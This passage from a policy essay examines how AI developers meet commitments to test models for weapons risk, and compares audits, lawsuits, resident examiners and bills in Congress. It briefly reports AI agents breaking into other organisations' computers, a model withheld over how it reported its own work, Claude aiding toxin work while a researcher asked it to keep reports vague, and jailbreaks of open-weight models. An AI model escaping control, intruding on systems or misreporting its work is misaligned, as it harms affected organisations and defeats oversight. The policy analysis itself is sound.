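| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Largely unimpeded; the researcher asked Claude to keep descriptions of the toxins vague in progress reports |

ABC7's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026), an Associated Press story, makes the safeguards sound more successful than they were. The filters clearly worked in the chikungunya case and limited the damage in the bird flu case, but in the other three cases Claude did most of what the scientists wanted before Anthropic acted. Banning accounts also worked only briefly, since the operator of the reselling service was back within days. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing all this, since it could have reported only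 the first case.

Anthropic explains that the filter let through the venom and toxin work by design. The filter was built to stop novices from making known weapons, while the venom and toxin work was original research by trained scientists on compounds that might become medicines or poisons. Anthropic concludes that filters alone can't separate these uses, and that only approved users should get its models' strongest biology abilities. The cases support that conclusion fairly well, though it also suits Anthropic's business, since the company already sells its models this way.

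Anthropic had tested Opus 5 before release without human biology experts. In the poxvirus case, the filter allowed the application because the research explicitly aimed to weaken a virus. An expert might have made the same call, but might also have asked before release whether the model could write a whole research proposal of this kind for a stranger. A misuse report is most useful when the company revisits its original assessment and says what it would now test differently.

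Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries. It said it was also withholding the specific biological agents and techniques, but it named chikungunya and identified the bird flu and poxvirus work. Naming them probably doesn't help an attacker, and it helps outside virologists judge whether Anthropic was right to worry. The reason for withholding the institutions is stronger, because Anthropic doesn't claim that any of the scientists meant harm, and publicity could expose them to harm.

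Outsiders still can't check much. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It didn't say how many biology accounts it investigated or wrongly suspected, so readers can't tell whether five cases is many or few. Anthropic alone judged what counted as worrying. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that companies are in an uncomfortable position when they make "value judgments at societal scale" without democratic oversight.

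Attestation could also help. Anthropic shared its findings on the chikungunya case with government authorities and the other AI companies involved, so some outsiders have seen part of the evidence. A biosecurity body could review a random sample of closed cases, including those where Anthropic decided nothing was wrong, and publish how often it agreed with Anthropic without naming any laboratory.

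## Whether developers keep these commitments

A developer can have a policy on weapons risk, publish a report under it, and still ignore the report's findings. Outsiders can read the policy and see whether a report came out on launch day. But usually only people inside the company know whether anyone listened to the virologists it consulted, or whether an objection from them would have delayed the launch.

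Outsiders also need to check whether a developer made the promise. Mistral, a French developer, and Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer now called Z.ai, signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024. They promised to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, held in Paris in February 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), neither had one by June 2026, more than 15 months after the deadline. DeepSeek and Alibaba had none either, but they hadn't signed the Seoul commitments, so they broke no promise there. Mistral may have shown a framework to a regulator in private, but that would not fulfill its promise to publish one.

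### Three studies that score developers

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked 16 companies against the promises they made in 2023 and 2024. The four researchers came from Brown, Harvard and Stanford. One of them, Rishi Bommasani, was also involved in the EU's code of practice, which the paper describes as unrelated work. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded 12 companies' frameworks on behalf of SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the index.

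| Study | What it graded | Evidence | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no items | Companies' own publications to the end of 2024 | OpenAI, 83% | Average 53% | Apple, 13% |
| Stelling and colleagues | 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria | The text of the frameworks | Anthropic, 34% | Median 18% | Cohere, 8% |
| Future of Life Institute | Nine companies on 37 indicators | Public documents and a company survey, to 3 June 2026 | Anthropic, C+ | Median D- | Mistral, F |

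Wang and colleagues gave a company a point only if it had published evidence of doing what the item described. Two team members independently scored all 480 combinations of company and item and agreed on 363, and the whole team settled the rest. The companies had promised red-teaming that included "drawing on independent domain experts" for every major new model. The team found evidence of outside red-teaming at eight of the 16 companies. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published evidence of red-teaming that covered all the risks named in the commitments, including biological, chemical and radiological weapons.

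On average the companies scored 64% for public reporting and 35% for red-teaming. The reporting score is higher partly because it includes items such as describing what the model can do, which all 16 companies did and any company selling a model would do anyway. Only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) had published safety evaluations. Microsoft came fourth overall with 73%, despite scoring no points for outside red-teaming or published safety evaluations.

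A missing point doesn't prove that a company broke a promise, because the companies promised to publish evidence only under the commitment on public reporting. Microsoft, for example, may have used outside testers without saying so. Companies can also be generous in describing their own compliance. Salesforce counted its bug bounty (a scheme that pays people who report flaws) towards its promise on AI systems, but didn't say whether the bounty covered its AI. Anthropic publishes a page listing what it has done on each commitment, which gives outsiders something to check.

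Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have managed serious risks for decades. This is a demanding standard, and they accept that low scores may be natural for such a young field. But they also note that a company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero on internal audit. Most of the 12 used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps, including a pause in development.

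Vague commitments make compliance hard to judge, because a company that promised to consider a pause can keep its promise without pausing. The study also graded only what companies wrote down, so a developer could score very well with a detailed framework and then ignore it.

For the index, seven AI researchers and governance specialists, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, graded the companies in six areas. They chose their own weights for the indicators, and the Future of Life Institute averaged their grades. The institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed. It also assumes that companies' official reports are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. That is a political position, and a company could reject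 it and still test its models carefully.

Wang and colleagues gave Anthropic 80%, Stelling and colleagues gave it 34%, and the index gave it a C+. The scores differ mostly because they measure different things. The first reflects whether the company had published any evidence, the second how its framework compares with an airline's or a nuclear operator's, and the third what a panel of experts thought of the company. Anthropic's first place in two of the studies is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the index's panel does its own scoring but uses SaferAI's criteria and evidence to grade safety frameworks.

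The index suggests that practice is getting worse at several companies. The previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), used evidence up to 8 November 2025. Between the two editions, OpenAI fell from C+ to C, and xAI and DeepSeek fell from D to F, while Meta rose from D to D+. Some of these grade changes may come from changes to the index, which gained a new panel member and new indicators on safety incidents and military use.

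### Which developers test for weapons risk

The index is the most useful of the three studies on weapons because it compares the tests each company reported for a particular model.

| Developer and model | Published results of chemical or biological tests | Outside help with weapons risk |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes | Nine biology and two chemistry experts; tests made with Dyno Therapeutics |
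| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Yes | SecureBio and the US government's CAISI |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | Testing firms covering several risks, including CBRN |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Yes | Deloitte, Faculty AI, SecureBio and Frontier Design |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Yes, but no risk level assigned | None specified |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | No | None commissioned |
| Alibaba Cloud, Qwen 3.5 Max | No | None made public |
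| DeepSeek, V4 | No | None made public |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | No | None made public |

Five of the nine companies published results and four reported outside help. The quality of that help varies. Two organisations tested GPT-5.5 for biological risk, and OpenAI listed only the government one as having no financial ties to the company. OpenAI also told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing finished after OpenAI staff were using the model widely. Meta said its outside tests were finished before its model was in wide use among staff.

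None of the nine companies reported asking independent experts to check its own evaluations. Such a check is stricter than consultation, because the reviewer would see the raw results and judge whether the company had interpreted them fairly. An outside virologist who tests a model for two weeks can't tell whether the company's other tests were sound.

None of the companies reported a controlled trial with people for its model in the table either. Anthropic had run such trials for its earlier Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenAI hadn't mentioned one since GPT-5. Google's earlier report on Gemini 3 Pro cited the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which used an older Gemini model. The companies broke no commitment, since none had promised a trial for every release, but the most recent trial becomes less informative with each new model.

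A developer's record can also change from one model to the next. Anthropic used eleven experts on Opus 4.7, held no sessions with human experts in biology or chemistry for Opus 5, and brought in specialists again for Mythos 5.1. An index that comes out twice a year and covers one model per company can miss such changes.

Asking companies the same survey question in successive years can expose weak answers. Zhipu AI claimed outside testing in 2025, but this turned out to be only an intention. In 2026, under its new name, the company said it had commissioned none for GLM-5. xAI, which admitted in 2025 that it had no outside testing, didn't return the 2026 survey.

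### Late and missing system cards

In 2023 Google and OpenAI promised to publish reports on significant new models. xAI wasn't part of that agreement, but it signed the Seoul commitments, which included a promise to be open about how it carried them out. All three later released a major model without a system card.

| Developer and model | Release | Report | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Model card about three weeks later | The release was experimental |
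| OpenAI, GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | No system card | It was not a frontier model |
| xAI, Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | Model card on 20 August | An adviser said the company had tested for dangerous abilities, but gave no results |

OpenAI's explanation is the most defensible. As Wang and colleagues note, the July 2023 promise covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and GPT-4.1 was arguably not one. But OpenAI made that judgment itself, and outsiders had no report they could use to check it.

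Google's explanation, that the release was experimental, is weaker. Google had presented Gemini 2.5 Pro as its most intelligent model, and the public could already use it. Calling a release experimental doesn't reduce what a user could learn from it about a pathogen. If that label were a valid reason not to publish a report, a company could avoid publishing one for months by keeping a model in its experimental phase.

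xAI's delay was the longest, at six weeks, and the company had missed another deadline that spring. It had published a draft safety framework in February 2025 and said it would finish a revised version within three months, but the revision came out in August. In July, the public therefore had neither a final policy nor any test results on whether Grok 4 could help with a biological weapon.

These cases predate California's law, which took effect in January 2026. A large developer must now publish its report by the time it releases a new model, so a three-week delay for a model the law covers would breach it. Calling a released model "experimental" is no longer much of an excuse.

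### Promises to pause

From 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to stop training or deploying a model if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. The third version, published in February 2026, replaced that promise with a commitment to consider a pause, depending partly on what competitors were doing.

Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on with weaker safeguards, the world could end up less safe. The least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the developer that stopped could no longer do safety research on the newest models. The argument is fair for dangers that several companies' models already pose, because if five chatbots could help someone make a nerve agent and one company withdrew its own, that person could still use the other four.

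The argument that a pause achieves little because competitors offer the same help is weaker for a company whose model is the first to cross a threshold. A pause would then keep the ability out of attackers' hands until competitors caught up, which might be long enough to build a better filter.

The panel behind the Future of Life Institute index called such changes a "moving goalpost". One member thought that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". The panel found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened their pause commitments. If each company will pause only when its competitors do, all of them can carry on and each can blame the rest. Before Anthropic's change, Stelling and colleagues had warned that companies that measure risk against their competitors could lower standards together.

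Anthropic didn't strictly break its old promise, since it changed the policy openly and gave its reasons. Stelling and colleagues complain that other framework revisions have weakened commitments without explanation, so outsiders can't tell a sensible update from a retreat. But outsiders can't rely much on a promise that a company can rewrite before keeping it becomes difficult.

Outside weapons experts who think a model has crossed a threshold can now only ask Anthropic to consider stopping, whereas they could once point to its written commitment to stop if the safeguards weren't ready. However, Anthropic's current framework provides for outside reviews of its risk reports and third-party checks on whether it follows its own procedures, and the index's panel rated the framework the most detailed of the nine companies' policies.

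By June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. They would slow or pause only if several well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify. Neither company said what would trigger or end a pause.

### Commitments that developers kept

Meta followed its framework fairly closely with Muse Spark. After testing the model without safeguards, Meta rated it "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons because it couldn't rule out that the model would contribute substantially to one of the attacks in its threat models. Meta then added safeguards, judged the remaining risk "moderate or lower", and published both findings. Anthropic did something similar with Claude Opus 4 in 2025, and Amazon retrained and retested its model after the radiological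 result.

Promises to add filters are easier to keep than promises to cancel a launch, because a filter annoys some customers, while a cancelled launch loses the company revenue and possibly its lead over competitors. Companies have also held models back, though over dangers other than proliferation.

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within the limits users set and on how it reported its own work, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, so it held back an update rather than its main product. The timing was still awkward, because its annual developer conference was the next day.

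Anthropic also held back Claude Mythos Preview in April, and a version reached the public several months later, according to KBC's *OpenAI scraps rollout of new model over safety concerns*. The delay looks reasonable if the company spent those months on safeguards, and less so if competitors had caught up.

Tony Cohn of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, welcomed OpenAI's decision. According to KBC, he added that developers alone shouldn't be responsible for safety and that independent regulators should verify it. His point applies even to good decisions, because OpenAI hasn't published the standard that Astra failed to meet, so outsiders can't tell whether a slightly better model would have passed.

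### Chinese developers

SemiAnalysis, a California research firm, counted 857 models that nine large Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6%, and only nine of those had results available at or before launch. The Indian Express's *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that the firm counted only specific results for a named model, such as tests of harmful output, refusals or dangerous abilities. A general statement that a company had tested its model didn't count.

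The 3.6% figure makes the companies look worse than they probably are. According to Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), the researchers didn't count a main model's result for its other sizes and versions. If a company releases a model in ten sizes and publishes test results for only the largest, it scores one out of ten. SemiAnalysis warned readers not to use the figures to rank companies by safety, or to treat a missing result as proof that nobody ran a test. It gave no comparable figure for American developers, and a release such as GPT-4.1 might well count against OpenAI under the same rules.

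Another of its findings, which doesn't depend on its counting method, is that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests of dangerous abilities covering hacking, biology and loss of control. This is consistent with the index, in which none of the three Chinese companies reported chemical or biological results.

China's rules explain part of this. Companies must pass a security assessment before they launch a public service, so the state may see tests that the public doesn't. But the Future of Life Institute found no binding national rule on frontier risks such as weapons. A draft Shanghai standard lists helping with biological or chemical weapons as a capability of concern, but it requires testing only for cyberattacks. The national AI Safety Governance Framework, which isn't binding, covers the risk that models spread knowledge of nuclear, biological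 and chemical weapons. The institute also criticised all three Chinese companies for deferring entirely to government guidance on the risks of highly advanced AI. If the companies do defer this way, stronger Chinese rules would probably do more than another voluntary pledge.

Outsiders can test many Chinese models because their developers publish the weights. The US testing centre CAISI found that the safeguards on Z.ai's GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those on the American models it used for comparison. The model seemed to resist jailbreaks (prompts written to get past safeguards) better than other Chinese open-weight models, but CAISI notes that this offers little protection because anyone who runs the model on their own computer can get around its safeguards.

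### Specialised biology models and small developers

Most of the promises and laws that these studies check don't apply to specialised biology models. The Epoch AI survey found that very few of these models have any safeguards. Their developers are often university groups that have signed no commitments and have no safety staff, so the lack of safeguards is poor practice but usually doesn't break a promise.

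Some developers take precautions anyway. The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of the training data for Evo 2, a 2025 model that analyses and generates DNA sequences. The institute reported that the model performed poorly on those viruses as a result. It also published the model's weights, so someone who has the missing genomes could train the model on them. The precaution helps most against people who lack the skill to do that.

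Smaller companies that signed commitments tend to score worse. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, while the eight that joined two months later averaged 45%. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, and the other companies averaged 41%. Large companies have more staff to write reports, and the Forum publishes guidance for its members.

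The commitments also suit some signatories badly. A firm that mostly builds products on other companies' models has few models of its own to test. Salesforce, for example, would have no reason to hire a virologist unless it trained a model with some knowledge of virology. Wang and colleagues recommend commitments that match what each company does.

A small firm can still meet both duties without any promise or law requiring it to, as Collaborations Pharmaceuticals did.

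### Whether consulting or publishing has the better record

Companies have a slightly better record of publishing assessments than of consulting outside experts. In the 2026 index, five of the nine companies had published chemical or biological results, and four of those five reported outside help with weapons risk, but a gap of one company is too small to prove much. In the White House study, eight companies showed evidence of outside red-teaming and only five had published safety evaluations, but that red-teaming could concern any kind of risk. Only two companies showed that their red-teaming covered weapons along with the other risks they had promised to examine.

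The comparison is uncertain because researchers learn of a consultation mainly when a company publishes something about it. The scores therefore probably understate how much consulting happens, especially on nuclear weapons, where advisers have the most reason to stay quiet.

Lists of broken promises consist mostly of failures to publish, because anyone can notice on launch day that a system card is missing, whereas a skipped consultation usually goes unnoticed. Developers may break their promises to consult experts just as often.

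It is fairly certain that a handful of large American companies publish results on weapons risk and that most other developers don't. It is much less certain how often experts change a company's decisions, because few companies explain what they did with the advice. OpenAI did explain this for gpt-oss.

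## Ways to check and enforce the duty

Companies rarely explain what they did with expert advice, so outsiders need ways to find out that don't rely on voluntary disclosure. A government could combine several of the five main options.

| Means | How it works | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audit | An outside organisation checks the company's claims against its private records | Deep access, weapons specialists, and rules on who picks and pays the auditor | The auditor wants to be hired again, or checks the wrong thing |
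| Investigation or lawsuit | A regulator or state demands evidence and seeks a penalty | A clear duty that the company may have broken | It usually starts after the harm |
| Submission to an expert body | The company sends its weapons tests to government specialists | A legal duty, secure storage, and staff who can judge the tests | Reports leak, or nobody acts on them |
| Resident examiners | Officials work inside the company while it builds models | A law, full access, and a supply of qualified officials | Examiners grow too close to the company, or officials misuse their power |
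| Standing forum | Developers, governments and weapons experts meet regularly to agree on limits | Regular attendance and some trust | It has no power over anyone who stays away |

### Independent audits

Outside testers measure what a model can do, while auditors check whether the company's statements about its tests and safeguards are true, using records the public never sees. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a paper by 48 authors led by Miles Brundage of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how much confidence an audit deserves. AVERI wants audits for all frontier developers. The weapons examples below are invented.

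| Level | What the auditor relies on | Example for a weapons assessment | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly the company's own information about one system | Rerunning a virology test on the release version | The best current practice; proposed as a minimum for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More private records, less of the company's word, and a view of the whole company | Reading the outside biologists' original comments and interviewing the staff who received them | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
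| AAL-3 | Still fewer assumptions | Checking that no test is missing from the records | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out serious deception | Confirming that the company didn't hide a dangerous result | Not yet feasible |

The step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 matters a lot for weapons, because an AAL-1 auditor could confirm that a model scored 41% on a test without learning that one of the company's three biologists thought it was the wrong test.

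An auditor's access also limits what they can catch. Suppose a company's testers had 2,000 conversations with a model, and its graders wrongly marked 100 of them as harmless. If the auditor picks 60 conversations at random and has a virologist reread them, there is about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the mistakes. If the company picks the 60, the chance may be zero. The auditor therefore needs the complete log and some way of knowing that it is complete, which is difficult below the top levels.

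A weapons audit would also need experts whom ordinary audit firms don't employ. Brundage et al. suggest that auditors subcontract or form consortia for expertise they lack, and propose an accreditation scheme with endorsements for particular specialties. An endorsement for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would be an obvious choice.

Auditors of weapons tests would also handle dangerous material. The group's suggestions include showing the most sensitive records to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises, or having an AI system summarise records that are too sensitive to share. The first approach is familiar from work with classified documents. The second seems risky for weapons tests, because the summary might omit a detail that a specialist would have noticed.

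Payment is a harder problem, because a company that chooses its own auditor can look for a lenient one. If one auditor in five is lenient, a company that hires at random has a 20% chance of getting a lenient one. If it approaches five and hires whichever seems most lenient, the chance that at least one of them is lenient rises to 67%. The group proposes standard contracts to stop companies shopping around, disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between companies and audit firms, and a body to oversee the auditors, like the one that oversees American accounting firms. Several of the 48 authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would probably get some of the work. That is a reason to discount their enthusiasm a little, though the proposals on independence would also restrict their own organizations.

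California has started to build part of this system with two recently signed laws, described in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models for safety, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. The federal government has only the September accord, whose signatories are due to hire auditors by 31 December.

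Audits also need to be backed by enforcement. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, previously led work on responsible AI at Meta. She says outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). An auditor can report that a company ignored its virologists, but someone else has to be able to delay the release.

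### Regulators and courts

The European Commission and California's attorney general have taken action against frontier developers since October 2026. Both cases concern AI agents that broke into other organisations' computers, and neither concerns a weapons assessment.

The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the break-ins in October. It plans to open formal proceedings as early as December, though the decision could slip to January, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Publicly the Commission says only that it has requested information and is assessing the replies.

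The EU's AI Act has exemptions for research, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers the break-ins (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Sources told Bloomberg that the Commission could treat them as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

That argument matters for weapons assessments too, because companies do their most sensitive biology testing before release, often on a version without safeguards. If the exemption covers everything that happens inside a company, the Commission can't object to careless handling of that version until there is a product. If the Commission's reported argument succeeds, it could ask who had access to that version and what stopped them from misusing it.

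On 16 November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its testing practices, and the company called the suit unfair, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The state alleges that the Hugging Face break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

If courts accept that kind of argument, a company that ignored a biologist's written warning before an attack would leave strong evidence that the harm was foreseeable. This would give companies a reason to act on warnings, but also a reason not to ask for them. A legal duty to consult would remove the second reason, because a company with no warnings on file would have to explain why.

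Lawsuits are slow, and a weapons assessment should be tested before a nerve-agent attack leads to a trial. In court, a state would also have to show that the chatbot's help made a difference, which is hard to establish even in controlled uplift trials.

California's disclosure law, SB 53, should allow earlier action. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi, Singer and colleagues (2026), explains that the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check the claims. The report calls the law a critical first step and recommends that California strengthen its supply of evaluators and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

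The state can trust developers' weapons assessments much more easily than it can verify them. A lawyer in the attorney general's office can see that a transparency report is missing, but needs a virologist to see that a test is irrelevant. Experts like these also move between companies and government. Of the people who worked on the Carnegie report, one is now at Anthropic, one is at OpenAI, and one is at the California office that receives companies' confidential risk summaries. They may all be excellent, but the case for waiting periods applies to officials as well as auditors.

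On 18 November, Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations under which the state, rather than the companies, would set baseline standards, and independent testers would check models throughout training, development and deployment. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. These are proposals, but a state standard could specify what counts as a credible weapons test, which SB 53 leaves to each company.

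### Sending evaluations to an expert body

A government could require companies to hand over their weapons tests routinely, even when it doesn't suspect a breach. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, a proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes how this might work in the United States. A government coordinator would receive reports of dangerous abilities from companies and others who find them, and would pass the important ones to agencies that can respond. Developers would also set up a way for independent researchers to report what they find.

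Suppose a company discovers that its model can help someone get a dangerous order past DNA suppliers' checks. The coordinator could tell the agency that works with the suppliers, and the suppliers could improve their checks before the company releases the model. Microsoft arranged something similar on its own for protein-design software.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, describes a scenario in which government specialists do the testing. A company gives the government 45 days' notice before using a new model internally, and a team arrives from a national laboratory. Each specialist covers one type of risk at every company, so a virologist who has tested five companies' models can tell whether the sixth is unusual, a comparison nobody inside one company can make. The 45 days may be tight if the company has to repair a filter and have the specialists recheck it.

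The federal testing centre is small, and if it had to review every large developer's weapons-risk tests now, many would probably go unread. A company could still truthfully say that it had submitted everything, which might reassure the public more than it should.

National governments would have to enforce the duty first, because the International Atomic Energy Agency is not able to for now. Pan and Cheng (2025) argue in *Unleashing AI for Peace* that the agency can't update its guidance as fast as AI develops and has no mandate to monitor models that terrorists might use.

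### Resident examiners and the bills in Congress

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an anonymous proposal published in November, would place federal examiners inside the companies that build the most advanced models, as is done at banks and nuclear power plants. The examiners would have full access to facilities and models and would check safeguards during development. They would deal only with national security, not content moderation or business decisions.

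The proposal also includes a common hazard scale, like the categories the Department of Energy uses for nuclear facilities. Within six months, federal agencies and the national laboratories would publish the levels and the safeguards each one requires. Companies currently define their thresholds differently, and the scale would give them a common meaning.

The proposal's penalties cover less than its examiners' powers do. The penalties apply to AI for high-risk military and intelligence missions, so a company whose public chatbot helped a poisoner might not be penalized. Nobody has signed the proposal, so it is hard to tell how much political support it has.

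Three bills in Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

| Bill | Who would test models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (a draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | An advanced model needs government approval before release |
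| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

Hashim and colleagues think SAFE is the strongest bill, but most of it would take effect only after 18 months, and several more generations of models would probably appear in that time. Any of the bills would work much better for weapons if it required the testers to include people who understand weapons.

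A power to block models can also go wrong. According to Rasser (2026) in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, the June order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide for 18 days. An examiner who finds a gap in a biology filter should be able to demand that the company fix it, or temporarily restrict biology questions, without cutting off every customer.

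Examiners who spend years in the same office may also start to see things the company's way. ARI's scenario has a sensible remedy, which is to use both resident examiners, who know the company, and separate visiting specialists, who don't have to go on working with its staff.

None of the bills will pass easily. Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Wiblin in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. They would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require, and 11 Republican senators and up to 40 House Republicans to override a veto. Wiblin thinks a strong AI bill could get 60 votes in the Senate but would struggle to survive a veto.

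Wiblin thinks smaller measures, such as whistleblower protections and mandatory incident reporting, have a better chance. Whistleblower protections could matter a good deal for weapons assessments if they covered contractors, whom California's law leaves out.

### What AI companies have asked for

In June 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI jointly called for laws to prevent people from using AI to create biological weapons. According to Semafor, they warned that AI systems "outperform PhD-level virologists" on many biotechnology questions.

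A law could punish users, make DNA suppliers check their customers, or require developers to test their models. Only the testing requirement would create a duty like the ones in California and the EU. Punishing users adds little, since someone willing to commit mass murder is unlikely to worry about an extra charge.

Some of the companies have since become more specific. On 30 November, Amodei proposed compulsory risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, evaluators embedded in companies, and government power to block unsafe models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. OpenAI has told Newsom that it supports annual independent audits. It also backs the FRONTIER Act, though it may have been endorsing an earlier version. Hashim and colleagues describe the current version as the least prescriptive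 of the three bills.

A company shows more commitment by supporting a particular duty that would have delayed one of its own releases than by supporting regulation in general, which requires no sacrifice from it.

### A standing forum

Auditors and examiners check a company against a standard, but developers and weapons experts still disagree about what the standard should be. Shaw and colleagues want a permanent forum to address this disagreement. The organisers of the Asilomar conference plan a second one for April 2027, with the UN Institute for Disarmament Research and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab. Shaw and colleagues report that several leading AI companies and several states have endorsed the process.

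A forum could do some things an inspector can't. Suppose five companies each find that their model helps with the same laboratory step. None knows whether the others have noticed, and rivals are unlikely to tell each other directly. A trusted group of weapons experts could hear from all five and judge whether real attackers get stuck at that step. The companies could then agree on a shared threshold.

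A conference's usefulness depends on who attends. Shaw and colleagues accept that many firms and investors don't yet see restraint on nuclear and biological weapons as their responsibility, and that a process run mainly by Western states and rich companies would lack legitimacy. They take inspiration from the Pugwash conferences, which brought scientists together during the Cold War. Those scientists mostly advised governments that controlled the weapons. A forum on AI would need people with the authority to change a release date, but companies could easily send staff without it.

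Meeting once a year is also too slow for advising on particular models. A permanent group that can talk securely between meetings would be more useful, and the organisers could set one up without a treaty.

### Whether careful companies pay for everyone else

A company that spends weeks on expert testing loses time relative to competitors that don't, and if it holds back a model, customers can buy a worse-tested one instead. Anthropic gave a similar reason for weakening its promise to pause.

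Competitive disadvantage is a weak objection to duties that impose little burden. Publishing the number of questions in a test, or the number of days outside biologists had to assess a model, gives competitors almost nothing. The objection is more reasonable when a duty delays a company's work. Amodei says Anthropic put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and few companies would do that every time if their rivals never did.

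The objection is therefore a better argument for a law that binds every large developer than for having no duty. ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups argued in a September letter to the Senate that voluntary transparency would keep falling short without binding federal standards. An American law wouldn't reach a developer abroad that publishes its model's weights, but it would remove the disadvantage among American companies, which compete mostly with one another.

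### Whether non-proliferation is the wrong model

*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025) makes the most serious criticism of putting weapons experts at the centre of AI policy. It describes the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, which works because a bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium, scarce materials that governments can guard. AI has no equivalent. Advanced chips come closest, but smugglers move them, rivals will learn to make them, and better algorithms reduce the need for them, while anyone can copy a trained model.

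They also argue that AI has uses across the whole economy, while the most important geopolitical use of splitting atoms is the bomb. Owning even an old nuclear weapon changes a country's position in the world, they add, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance.

Horowitz and Kahn are right about treaties that try to stop AI from spreading. Even Shaw and colleagues, who run a non-proliferation institute's AI project, write that AI fits poorly with treaties built around things states can count and limit. Pan, who helped draft the Asilomar Principles, wrote with Cheng that controls modelled on nuclear safeguards were no longer sufficient, because anyone can run an open model on their own hardware.

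The duty to consult weapons experts doesn't depend on AI being like plutonium. A developer asks a chemist about nerve agents because the chemist understands them. The experts' advice is useful even if nobody can control the spread of models, and perhaps more so, since a company then has only one chance to get an open release right.

Horowitz and Kahn also name the US Food and Drug Administration among their preferred models for governing AI. Drug companies must give the agency evidence that a medicine is safe before selling it, and the agency's specialists can refuse approval. Requiring AI companies to submit a weapons assessment before release is much like this.

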